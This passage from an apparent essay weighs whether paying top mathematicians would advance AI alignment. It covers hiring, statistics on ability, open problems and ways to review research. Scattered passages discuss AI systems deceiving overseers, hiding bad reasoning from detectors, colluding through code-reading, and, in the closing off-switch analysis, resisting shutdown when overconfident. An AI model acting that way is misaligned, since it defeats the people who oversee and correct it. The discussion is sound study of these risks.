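At the reported price, two years would have cost $1 million, enough to pay for four researcher-years at $250,000 each. A watermarking method, a new research group and some publicity are a reasonable return on $1 million, but they would look like a poor return on the $10 million that two years would cost at Colbourn's rate.

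In late 2022 Aaronson also set out what he called "reform" AI alignment, an alternative to the view he associated with the field's longer-standing researchers. He discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on alignment research. Colbourn hoped that outsiders would bring fresh ideas, and Aaronson did. It is less clear that a panel of established researchers would have chosen him or welcomed his disagreement.

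His case cannot settle much by itself. He was one person, he was half-persuaded before anybody asked, and the story is famous because he said yes. If commenters asked 50 other theorists the same question and were ignored, we probably wouldn't know about it.

### Theorists on ordinary pay

Aaronson noticed that he was following his former student Christiano into AI safety. Christiano had worked with him as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a course project became their joint paper on quantum money. Christiano then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working on AI safety part time, and afterwards left quantum computing. He helped start OpenAI's safety group and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the small non-profit where Winer works.

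According to Aaronson, Christiano was largely responsible for bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety. One example is the proposal to have two AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge, which might help the judge spot errors it could not have found alone. This work was one of two things that attracted Aaronson to the subject. A funder in 2012 who wanted an eminent theorist would have chosen Aaronson, then a professor, over Christiano, then a student, but Christiano turned out to matter more to the field. This is obvious only in hindsight, and most promising students do not become as influential.

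ARC has since hired other theorists on salaries rather than superstar fees, and it has published early results. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues wrote about the "presumption of independence", which means estimating something by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. Number theorists use it to predict how often two primes differ by 2, a prediction nobody has proved. ARC wants to make such estimates systematic and apply them to neural networks, to judge how likely a system is to do something terrible that is too rare to show up in testing.

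Two ARC researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tried a version of this on small language models in 2024. They estimated the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find, and several of their methods beat simple sampling. The best methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, while the approach closer to ARC's theory came second. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. This is the sort of progress one would expect from good researchers working steadily, and it does not show whether a Fields medallist would have made it faster.

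The British-led Alignment Project now uses public money to fund similar work in universities, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Tao's hypothetical $10 million would have used about half of the original £15 million fund. The project's grantees applied for the money, so they were already interested, and their work is too recent to have much of a track record.

### MIRI's workshops and its missing job advertisement

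MIRI, the organisation most often urged to hire Tao, had tried for years to interest mathematicians, partly through research workshops. In the debate reproduced in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, Kokotajlo recalled that MIRI "paid high-caliber academics in relevant fields to engage with them at one point", but he was writing from memory and gave no names, sums or results. If he was right, MIRI had tried something like Zerner's idea of paying Tao for a single conversation, and an account of what happened would be more useful to a funder than most of the forum arguments.

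Kokotajlo had also heard that Open Philanthropy once tried recruiting through LinkedIn, without success. He argued that if six-figure salaries could draw clever people to alignment, MIRI would have received applications from mathematicians who thought the whole subject was science fiction but had extended one of MIRI's theorems and wanted a job. He had never heard of such a case.

Other readers thought the explanation was simpler. One asked whether MIRI had any well-paid research posts open, since according to its website it was hiring less than in recent years. Another was astonished to learn that anyone was offering six figures for alignment work, and said he might have signed up had he known. The lack of applicants is weak evidence about whether people would have accepted the offer, because some had not heard of it.

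MIRI's hiring process was also discouraging. In 2022 it recommended that candidates for a research fellowship attend at least one of its workshops, go to several meetings of a local discussion group, and publish new ideas on its forum before applying. One reader, Froolow, searched for ten minutes and found that the last listed workshop had taken place in 2018. He compared the process to a timeshare sales pitch. He also worked out that the discussion group nearest to Tao's office was a six-hour drive away, and concluded that MIRI's hiring strategy excluded Tao by design.

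That criticism is fair, though limited. Yudkowsky had said MIRI would pay Tao if he showed up, but the published hiring process required people to work unpaid first. After FTX had collapsed and MIRI had shifted its focus to public advocacy, a commenter checked its hiring page and found it about the same.

Requiring people to show interest first may still have helped, because it selected those who would think about the problem without being paid. The best-known mathematical result of MIRI's workshop years is "logical induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, such as one about a distant digit of pi, before anyone has proved them. The paper treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and counts them as sensible if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited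 profits while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant earned his doctorate in mathematics at UCLA, where Tao teaches. He joined MIRI at the start of his career, for a researcher's salary, because he wanted to work on AI alignment.

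## Is mathematical ability what alignment research lacks?

Yudkowsky rejects the $5 million offers in item 40 of *AGI Ruin*, a 43-point list he published in June 2022 to explain why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He concedes that powerful talents who are interested in the problem and have done their reading, especially if they are still in their twenties, are likelier to make core contributions than "a random bloke off the street". He expects little from other prizewinners. Garrabrant, who came to alignment early and by his own choice, comes close to the one kind of outsider Yudkowsky makes an exception for.

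People usually quote item 40 as a remark about money, but Yudkowsky makes four claims in it about the people themselves:

1. They proved their genius in fields with tight feedback loops, where researchers soon learn whether a result is good, and they may not do equally great work without them.
2. They chose a field where their genius would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
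3. They probably lack the particular ability that alignment requires, which he calls "the mysterious gears", because few people have it.
4. They would not know where the real difficulties lie, or be able to tell good alignment work from bad.

His doubt about the funders' judgement is a separate problem, which would remain even if the mathematicians were perfect for the job.

### Working without quick answers

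Mathematicians usually find out whether they are right because someone checks their proofs. Nobody can check in the same way whether a method will control a system far cleverer than its makers. Yudkowsky thinks people will find out only when they first run such a system, and that if the method fails, nobody will survive to improve it. A mathematician who has relied on frequent correction since childhood might struggle without it. When Tsimerman announced that he would work on safety at OpenAI, the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni wrote that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", BetaKit reported.

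The careers of Voevodsky and Aaronson offer some support for this, since both did better with questions they could state exactly.

But mathematicians get slower feedback than Yudkowsky assumes. Learning whether anyone needed a theorem takes longer than checking its proof, and it can take decades to learn whether a new definition is useful. Checking also sometimes misses errors. In 2019 the researcher Andrew Critch published, in a leading logic journal, a theorem about programs that cooperate by reasoning about each other. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, an AI model found a gap in the proof, and Critch corrected the theorem in July 2026.

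Gowers divided mathematicians into problem solvers, who answer questions, and theory builders, who look for the right concepts. Yudkowsky's doubt applies better to problem solvers, who often work on questions that other people have already made precise.

Readers debated much the same point in the November 2021 discussion. One commenter thought that alignment lacked skill at using existing knowledge to build mental models that make correct predictions in a new domain, rather than mathematical ability. The commenter thought that mathematicians explore a domain that is already known. They suggested that political forecasting might be a better test, and would have been more excited about Tao if he had forecasting as a hobby.

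An opponent replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for creating new domains of thought, whereas forecasters mostly combine data and expert opinion, and too much creativity might even hurt them. The opponent also thought the best mathematicians might be more than 1,000 times better than the average researcher. The sceptic agreed that differences that large exist among alignment researchers too, but denied that the best mathematicians would be the best alignment researchers. The sceptic eventually accepted that a genius for inventing new mathematics may correlate quite highly with talent for alignment, but doubted that anyone could still use that potential after a career in pure mathematics.

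Another reader offered a 2009 blog post by Tao, on how a boat can sail into the wind or faster than the wind, as evidence that he is good at modelling messy phenomena. An ideal sail only deflects the air, so it can change the direction of the boat's motion relative to the air but not the speed. An ideal hydrofoil, a wing under the hull, does the same relative to the water. Suppose the wind blows at 10 knots and the boat is at rest on the water, so that it moves at 10 knots relative to the air. The sail can redirect that motion so that the boat travels downwind at 20 knots. The hydrofoil can then turn the boat upwind, still at 20 knots, which is 30 knots relative to the air, and the sail can turn it downwind again at 40 knots. Without friction, the boat could keep gaining speed this way without limit.

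A reader who cared about conceptual alignment research thought Tao was great at one of the main skills it needs, finding the few facts that matter in a confusing situation. His model of sailing faster than the wind does show that skill. But sailors had been doing this for a long time, so Tao knew what his model had to explain, while an alignment researcher has to decide which facts matter about systems that nobody has built.

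### Tao or Scholze?

Some supporters of recruiting a mathematician thought the wrong one had been chosen. The commenter who preferred Scholze for bringing order to unsettled areas also thought he was probably the greatest active mathematician, and mentioned his interest in software that checks proofs.

That interest is relevant to the argument about feedback. In 2020 Scholze was not entirely certain of his proof of a central theorem in his new foundations for parts of geometry and analysis, and his colleagues could not easily correct him. He publicly asked users of such software to verify the theorem, and they finished in 2022.

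Besides Tao's range, his supporters mentioned his work on image processing, and one hoped that his fame would attract others.

In a 2026 LessWrong thread, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a participant who was very pessimistic about alignment complained that researchers seldom sit with an unresolved question for years or rebuild their basic concepts. The participant named Scholze and Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry, as people who do. Scholze is therefore the better model if alignment mainly lacks concepts, but Tao's range is more useful if the field already has some good problems that are too hard for the people working on them. The commenter who proposed Scholze thought he was far too busy transforming mathematics to want to switch.

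### Why they chose mathematics

Yudkowsky also counts the mathematicians' choice of field against them, arguing that people who cared most about where they were needed would have gone to work there. This argument is weak for older mathematicians. Tao, for example, finished his doctorate in the 1990s, before anyone had founded an organisation to work on alignment.

The argument is stronger for people who heard about the problem and stayed away. Aaronson stayed away for years, but because he could see nothing useful to do, not because he wanted glory. Tsimerman pursued the Fields Medal by choosing work that would impress the judges, which is the behaviour Yudkowsky describes. But according to BetaKit, he also co-wrote a paper in 2025, before he won the medal, on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI leads to the deaths of most or all people.

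Yudkowsky's own list weakens the objection further. In item 38 he writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. If so, alignment researchers are as drawn to visible success as mathematicians, and a funder who rejected mathematicians for this reason would have almost nobody left to hire. In item 43 he imagines a world that survives, in which half the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead and "made real progress there". String theory is among the most mathematical parts of physics, so he evidently thinks such people could help if they started young and of their own accord.

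### The odds of finding one talent by selecting for another

The argument that the right ability is rare can be expressed in numbers. Suppose that mathematical ability and alignment ability both follow a bell curve across the population, with a correlation of 0.5, about the same as between the heights of fathers and sons. Nobody has measured the real correlation because there is no test for alignment ability.

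A mathematician who is one in a million stands 4.75 standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and one in 44 is more than two.) Multiplying by the correlation gives the mathematician's expected alignment ability, which is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, or one person in 115. This person would probably be good at alignment, but every large university has people who are just as good.

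Some mathematicians will be better at alignment research than expected. Their ability at it is spread around 2.4 standard deviations above the population average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. Suppose that a breakthrough takes someone 4 standard deviations above the population average, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches. That is 1.9 of the mathematicians' smaller standard deviations above their own average, so each has about a 3% chance of reaching it. A random member of the population has a 0.003% chance, roughly 950 times lower.

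| Correlation | Expected alignment ability | How rare that is | Chance of exceeding 4 standard deviations | Compared with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 standard deviations | 1 in 13 | 0.35% | 110 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1 in 115 | 3% | 950 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,300 | 17% | 5,400 times |

Yudkowsky can point out that only 3% of such geniuses would be good enough. A funder would have to hire 23 of them, for $115 million at Colbourn's price, to have an even chance of getting at least one who was. Colbourn can reply that being such a genius improves the odds 950-fold, more than any other fact a stranger could look up about a person. Both figures can be true of the same mathematician, so the dispute is about the unknown correlation and what else the money could buy.

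If "the best" in Kokotajlo's guess means people more than 4 standard deviations above the mean in alignment research ability, a $10 million offer needs a 4% or a 40% chance of hiring one of them, depending on how good the alternative researchers are. If mathematical ability and alignment research ability have a correlation of 0.5, the mathematician's chance of being one of them is just under 4%. At a correlation of 0.7, it is well above 4% but still below 40%. For a $5 million offer, the required chances halve to 2% and 20%, and a correlation of 0.5 is just enough to reach 2%.

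The comparison with a random person also overstates the mathematician's advantage, because funders choose among people who have technical degrees and have already tried the work. Suppose that a work trial in alignment has a correlation of 0.7 with alignment ability. Someone who scores in the top one in 2,900 on that trial has the same expected ability as the one-in-a-million mathematician, and is far easier to find. The mathematician still has a better chance of exceeding 4 standard deviations, at 3% against about 1%, because the funder is less certain of their ability, which could be much higher or lower than expected. If a few people do most of the useful research, that favours the mathematician. But a funder could give the mathematician the trial as well, and Colbourn's retreat would be a crude version of it.

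Bell curves may also be the wrong model for these abilities. A correlation that holds among ordinary people often weakens among the very best, where training and temperament matter more, which would lower all the chances in the table.

### Can anyone learn where the difficulties are?

Yudkowsky's claim that mathematicians would not know what needs doing has some recent support. The mathematician who started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reported that people who had run leading research groups for decades were joining OpenAI without considering the risk of extinction "for five minutes".

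That kind of ignorance can be corrected. The same mathematician had talked to about 20 colleagues and students and persuaded them that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. A year earlier, colleagues had stared in disbelief when the subject came up, but now they asked what they should do. The mathematician had no good answer and mainly hoped to persuade them not to help AI companies build more powerful systems.

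Others in the thread doubted that an answer existed. The participant who admired Scholze thought it infeasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter, and estimated that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would come nowhere near a solution. Another thought many of the foundational problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician who sometimes thinks about them agreed.

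Logical counterfactuals are an example of an ill-defined problem. An AI system deciding what to do might need to work out what would follow if its own program gave a different output. If the program is fixed, that is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Nobody has a satisfactory account of what the question means, so someone has to settle by philosophical argument what would count as a good answer before anyone can prove anything about it.

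In 2025 a LessWrong user, Simon Skade, asked whether people could acquire the missing ability. He distinguished two kinds of intelligence. One is roughly what IQ tests measure, such as speed, memory and pattern recognition. The other is the habit of building a deep, consistent picture of the world over many years and noticing tiny contradictions in it. His extreme examples were Tao and von Neumann for the first kind, and Einstein and perhaps Yudkowsky for the second. People strong in the first kind have many ideas, while those strong in the second can tell which ideas are wrong. Skade thought the field most lacked the ability to judge progress, though it might also need more ideas.

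Skade asked whether Tao at 20 would become a "super-Einstein" of alignment if he were motivated, trustworthy and taught by Yudkowsky among others. He guessed that some ways of thinking could be taught and would help very gifted people the most. He considered the real Tao too old, and had in mind two unnamed people aged 22 or under who he thought might be of similar ability.

His guess about training rests only on his impressions of famous people, and a classification of past physicists is a poor basis for spending $5 million. But a funder would need to know whether people can learn the second kind of ability. If they can, a fellowship should look like an apprenticeship and go to people much younger than most Fields medallists. If they can't, the funder has to find those who already have it, and mathematical prizes may be a bad guide to who they are.

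In 2021, the commenter who wanted forecasters believed that people past a certain age seldom change their beliefs. The commenter had not known how old Tao was and called his age a real crux of the disagreement. Tsimerman was 38 when he announced his move, and Aaronson was 41. Both changed their work in mid-career, although neither had to change his mind much about whether AI could be dangerous.

### Alignment problems that are already mathematics

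A funder could avoid much of this difficulty by having someone else find the problems. Levine does this in his survey, which is arranged by branch of mathematics. Each part ends with open problems that a mathematician who knows nothing about AI safety could start on. Three of these problems illustrate how much ability such work demands and how far it is from producing a safe AI system.

The problem closest to Tao's own work is how a language model stores concepts. At each stage of its calculation, the model represents the text as a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, yet it seems to store millions of concepts. Elhage and colleagues proposed that each concept is a direction in the space of these lists, and that the directions overlap slightly. For example, five concepts could be represented by five arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a page 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring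 concepts are active at once, the model adds their arrows, and measuring the sum along either arrow gives 1.31 instead of 1. The model can still work with these errors as long as few concepts are active at the same time.

Compressed sensing explains why so many concepts can fit in a model's activations. If 100 concepts out of a million are active, roughly 900 numbers (100 × ln(10,000)), up to a constant factor, are enough to identify exactly which ones. But the theorem assumes that the directions representing the concepts are already known, and nobody knows them all for a trained model.

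Researchers try to find the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild the model's lists of numbers by combining as few directions as possible. Levine asks when this method recovers the true directions and when it merges concepts that often occur together. If nearly all the French texts in the data were legal texts, for example, the autoencoder might find one direction for both French and law. Someone searching a model for signs of deception would want to know whether the autoencoder had merged deception with something harmless.

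Another problem comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until it fits the examples, but a vast number of settings fit them equally well and behave differently on other inputs. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and it still did so when the coin was somewhere else.

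Watanabe's theory is about how plentiful a network's low-error settings are. For example, a network might have just two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If its error is *a*² + *b*², the settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc of area about 0.0003. If its error is *a*²*b*², only one of the numbers has to be close to zero, so these settings form a cross of area about 0.22, some 700 times larger. Watanabe's learning coefficient measures how quickly the region of low-error settings shrinks as the permitted error falls. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the cross. He proved that an ideal statistical learner comes to favour the solutions with the smallest coefficient, and that its expected error after *n* examples is about the coefficient divided by *n*.

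Instead of learning in this ideal way, real networks follow a single path, repeatedly adjusting their settings to reduce the error. In one simplified kind of network, the error falls in steps with long flat stretches in between. Levine asks for a proof or disproof that something like Watanabe's coefficient rises each time the error drops. The coefficient is undefined on the flat stretches, so whoever solves the problem must first define it there, which is theory building on a small scale.

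Even if this work succeeds, Levine points out, nothing in the theory guarantees that the favoured solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut. He also asks, as a mathematical question about the coin game, how likely a small network is to learn "move right". The answer is unknown even for a network with two neurons in its hidden layer, and commercial models have billions of adjustable numbers.

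The remaining example is the subject of Critch's theorem. Two programs can read each other's code, and each must choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. In 2014 Christiano, Yudkowsky and four co-authors proved that two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first find a proof about the other.

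Their proof uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a particular statement has a proof, it is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement is true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the statement does have a proof.

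A real program has to stop searching eventually, and Levine asks how long the search must be. If the length grows moderately with the complexity of the programs, AI agents might one day make deals this way. If it grows too quickly, the theorem will remain of only theoretical interest. But agents that can read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for.

These problems partly answer Yudkowsky's claim, because a mathematician who does not know where the difficulties lie could still solve a problem that somebody else has shown to matter. But Levine has not fully shown that the problems on his list matter. He reports that an AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight while he slept, and that he had another model check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. A problem could pass that check and still be so poorly chosen that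 even a brilliant solution would not help.

Levine doesn't treat alignment as only a mathematical problem either. He gives the example of a company that wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit" and instead measures success by the time people spend on the platform. The system can then score well by making people angry or anxious. He thinks defining and measuring what a system should do requires philosophers and economists as well as mathematicians.

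### Proofs and experiments

Most safety work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 has been experimental, and much of it needs only modest mathematics. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, found that in several publicly released chat models, a single direction in the model's internal activations controls whether it refuses a request. Adding that direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. This work takes first-year linear algebra, patience, programming skill and models to experiment on, so a Fields medallist would have no obvious advantage at it.

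Companies also rely heavily on reading the text that models write while they reason. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack used this text to learn how the agents had planned it. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If that continues, researchers will need to understand the numbers inside the models, and singular learning theory and the work on concepts might help them do so.

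Some experienced researchers have concluded that experiments will not be enough. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, members of the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and of Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, founded a non-profit called Sequent in June 2026 because they thought that "alignment is not on track". They have since renamed it Resolution. In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that AI companies' experimental programmes were unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superhuman system is trained, that things would go well. It is pursuing a mixture of theory and experiments, and admits that all of its approaches could fail. A group that studies the foundations of agency later joined. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, its members say they were attracted by colleagues who "share our love for theory".

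The field wants more theory, but there is less evidence that it lacks willing people with technical training. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, the project supports fields including information theory and cryptography. The number of applications doesn't measure ability, though, and nobody knows whether any of the applicants is the sort of person Yudkowsky is looking for.

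AI systems may also soon do much of the proving. In 2021 one commenter suggested that Tao's research on the Navier–Stokes equations might be relevant to alignment, because he had explored whether a fluid could behave like a computer that copies itself. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that OpenAI's agents have since solved the famous problem about those equations by finding a case in which the equations break down.

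Resolution is planning for that kind of help. It wants to automate as much alignment research as it can, and its founders think theory makes this easier by giving them better ways to choose research directions. Coefficient Giving has granted it up to $160 million, sixteen times what people once suggested paying Tao. Resolution will receive $108 million of that regardless, and the other $52 million depends partly on whether it can hire the people it needs.

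## Could anyone tell whether the work was good?

Coefficient Giving evidently judged Resolution's plans promising, but Yudkowsky doubts that funders can make such judgements. In the edition of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, he writes that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place". He expects that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress people are making. If he is right, a funder could hire the right mathematician and fail to recognise a great discovery.

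He thinks this partly because researchers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems, in which many of the problems may not appear. One such problem is an AI that behaves well only to deceive the people overseeing it. He writes that, knowing nothing else, one might guess that this problem appears about as early as the average one, so around half of the problems of superintelligent systems would appear only after it does. A method could therefore pass every test available today and still fail on more powerful systems.

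The right idea may also look unremarkable. For decades most neural networks used a fragile function called the sigmoid inside each layer. Researchers then switched to max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked much better. Anyone could have tried the simpler function on an ordinary network and seen the improvement, but alignment researchers cannot test a method for controlling a superhuman system in the same way.

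Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list the same month. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. If Christiano is right, a funder can get some evidence about a fellow's work from how well it controls existing systems.

Yudkowsky believes that very few people can judge the work. In the passage that Colbourn quotes, he writes that funders could not tell good work from bad unless he stood over their shoulders evaluating everything, and that he lacks the physical stamina for it.

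### What a buyer can check

Kokotajlo also thinks the judges' time is the scarce resource. In *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, he says money works well when people can be paid to raise a measurable number, because this takes little of the buyer's time. When the result is hard to measure, even a contractor who is owed only a fee takes up a good deal of the buyer's time. In his experience, some people claim to care about alignment when they don't, and their work tends to be mediocre, but someone has to read it to find that out.

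He also suggested that research questions differ so much in importance that one good paper on a very important question is worth more than ten great papers on moderately important ones. A reviewer therefore has to judge how important the question is as well as how well the paper answers it.

Kokotajlo argues that money cannot simply buy good work, citing tiny start-ups that beat giant corporations with far more to spend. He finds it implausible that all of these corporations are incompetent. But a large company can also lose because it decides slowly or does not want to undercut its own products, so the example only partly supports him.

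Forum users who discuss the problem often cite the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) tells the story of Louis XV of France. The king died of smallpox in May 1774 despite having some of the most respected doctors in Europe. Dairy farmers knew that people who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox. During the same wave of the disease, an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox. They stayed immune for life.

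Wentworth argues that if the king had offered a fortune for protection, he could not have told Jesty apart from the faith healers and sellers of fake remedies who would also have come forward. His own doctors would probably have warned him against the farmer. Studying medicine himself might not have helped, because some of the people offering to teach him would also have been frauds.

A commenter under the essay pointed out that if the king had known about proper trials, he could have paid for one comparing people who had received cowpox with people who had not. No AI-risk funder can buy an equivalent trial for superhuman AI, so Wentworth's argument applies better to alignment than to smallpox.

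Buyers can sometimes check a skill they don't have. Another commenter described a buyer who cannot tell red from green and has two balls that look identical to them. A seller claims the balls are different colours. The buyer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A seller who is guessing has a one in two chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the buyer is nearly certain that the seller can see a difference, but still doesn't know whether the colours matter for anything.

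Wentworth wrote in the same discussion that the main difficulty is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, not finding out which expert is right about a checkable fact. An alignment fellow would be paid largely to work out which questions matter.

### Panels and votes

Colbourn says that having leading alignment researchers choose the fellows solves half of this problem, because the funder no longer needs to be an expert. He suggests that the other half, giving people the right incentives, might best be done without money, which is awkward for a plan built around a $5 million salary.

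The funder still has to choose the panel, and someone who cannot recognise a good alignment researcher may not recognise a good judge of them either. A panel of the most respected people is only as reliable as researchers' opinions of one another. *Alignment Fellowship*, a LessWrong post, proposes a vote instead. Each member of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, would have one vote, which they could pass to somebody else. Anyone could nominate anyone, and the top three would each receive two years of funding to work on whatever they chose. The post's author thought this would find talent at least as well as a committee and take less time overall.

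Voting evens out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the voters share, and members of one forum have read many of the same things. The vote also happens before the work exists, so the funder cannot use it to judge whether the work was good.

Alignment researchers and their readers disagree even about the work of the people a funder would most likely consult. In the November 2021 discussion about hiring Tao, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had made only minor direct contributions to technical research. Another objected that Yudkowsky came up with the idea of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and that researchers with a quite different approach work on it.

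A funder could measure how serious such disagreements are. Wentworth suggested questioning several supposed experts at the same time without letting them coordinate their answers. The funder could give the same ten papers to two panels and compare their verdicts. If the panels hardly agreed, that would support Yudkowsky's view that the field cannot recognise progress, though panels that agreed might still share a mistake.

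In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers to see how often they would agree. They disagreed about 43. Because each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, each rejected more than half of those that the other accepted. Reviewers of theoretical alignment work would probably agree less, because they have less evidence to judge by than machine-learning researchers, who can run each other's programs and compare the results.

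### What a retreat can reveal

The two-week retreat would let the panel judge candidates before the work had produced any results. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, a proposal on the charity crowdfunding site Manifund, describes a longer version. Its organisers sought at least $179,520 in donations for a month-long seminar on the topics they thought people must understand to make a serious attempt at the problem. With more money, they would give about ten of the most promising participants grants to continue for another 11 months. The month-long seminar would cost about one twenty-eighth as much as a single fellow on Colbourn's terms.

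A month is long enough to see how fast somebody learns and whether they notice when an argument fails. In the 2021 discussion, the commenter who doubted that mathematicians were the right people still thought a trial would work. The commenter argued that alignment researchers could tell whether someone's early thoughts had potential, just as English professors could tell whether Terence Tao or Elon Musk had a talent for writing. Another commenter disagreed, finding it laughable that safety researchers might judge Tao a poor fit when nobody has yet aligned a general AI and many researchers disagree about the right approach.

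As the opponent argued, the comparison with English professors is weak. Professors have read thousands of books that most of them agree are good, while alignment researchers have no solved case to compare a newcomer's ideas with. But this argument also undermines the proposal to hire Tao, because alignment researchers who cannot judge a newcomer's ideas cannot tell whether he is suitable. The funder would then be relying on his reputation in mathematics.

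The rough research plan that Colbourn wants to see after the retreat would not help the panel much in choosing between two serious candidates. The panel would have to decide whose plan addressed a central part of alignment, and its members would probably disagree about that.

### Reviewing a random sample

Daniel Kirmani, the reader who debated Kokotajlo in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, proposed a way to save reviewers' time. The funder would ask people to produce a large amount of alignment research, thoroughly review a small random sample of it, and pay each person according to the sample's quality.

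Suppose ten fellows each write a paper a month, and a senior researcher needs two weeks to review one properly. Reviewing all 120 papers would take 240 weeks, or nearly five years. If the funder instead draws two papers from each fellow, the reviews take 40 weeks. The reviewer scores each paper from 0 to 10, and the fellow earns $500,000 times the average score, up to $5 million.

| Fellow's 12 papers | Chance that the reviewer reads a good one | Average pay |
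|---|---|---|
| All score 5 | 100% | $2.5 million |
| Three score 5, nine score 0 | 45% | $625,000 |
| One scores 10, eleven score 0 | 17% | $417,000 |

Fellows cannot earn more by padding their output, and because they don't know which papers the reviewer will read, they have a reason to take care over all of them. But the scheme is unfair to the last fellow. If this fellow's one good paper is the breakthrough the funder was hoping for, there is a five in six chance that the reviewer does not draw it, the fellow earns nothing, and the breakthrough goes unread.

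Checking a random sample of papers works badly if Kokotajlo is right that a few are worth far more than the rest, because the sample could miss those few. A better rule might be to let each fellow nominate one paper. The reviewer would then need only 20 weeks, and the fellow with the breakthrough would earn $5 million. This relies on fellows knowing which of their papers is best, and Yudkowsky doubts that newcomers can tell good alignment work from bad.

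Neither rule makes the reviewer a better judge. If the reviewer is too easily impressed by elegant mathematics, fellows will write more of it. Yudkowsky describes the same effect in AI training, where developers who train a system against a detector of bad thoughts get partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Kirmani suspected that review might not be necessary. He thought the hard part was gathering the best people, who could then simply be told to work on the subject, as at the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. One of Colbourn's readers also cited the Manhattan Project, along with the wartime effort to break the German Enigma cipher, but noted that people may remember such projects because they succeeded. The results in all of these cases were also easy to recognise, because a bomb explodes,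 a transistor amplifies a signal, and a correctly deciphered message is readable German.

### What a proof settles

Mathematicians' work might be easier to review because they can prove their results. They can write definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language using a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

Machine checking would help. Lean would have rejected the faulty proof of Critch's theorem about cooperating programs, which went uncorrected for seven years in a leading journal. Such checks would matter even more for fellows who kept their results secret. One reader in the debate with Kokotajlo said that MIRI considered it dangerous even to hint that some research directions might be fruitful. Under such a rule, only a few people would check the work for mistakes.

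But Lean cannot check whether a theorem's assumptions are true of a real AI system. A well-known example is the off-switch game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2016 to study when a robot would let a person switch it off.

The robot is considering an action that would be worth either +10 or −10 to the person. The person knows which, but the robot knows only that the chance of +10 is 60%. It wants whatever the person wants, and it has three options:

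- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore waits. This result can be proved in general. If *U* is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than either 0 or the average of *U*. So a robot that is unsure what a person wants never does worse, on average, by leaving the off switch with someone who always decides correctly. The proof takes a few lines and would be easy to check in Lean.

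Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only for a person who is wrong less than 5% of the time. In general, the robot waits only if the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. So a robot that is very confident but mistaken about what people want will ignore them.

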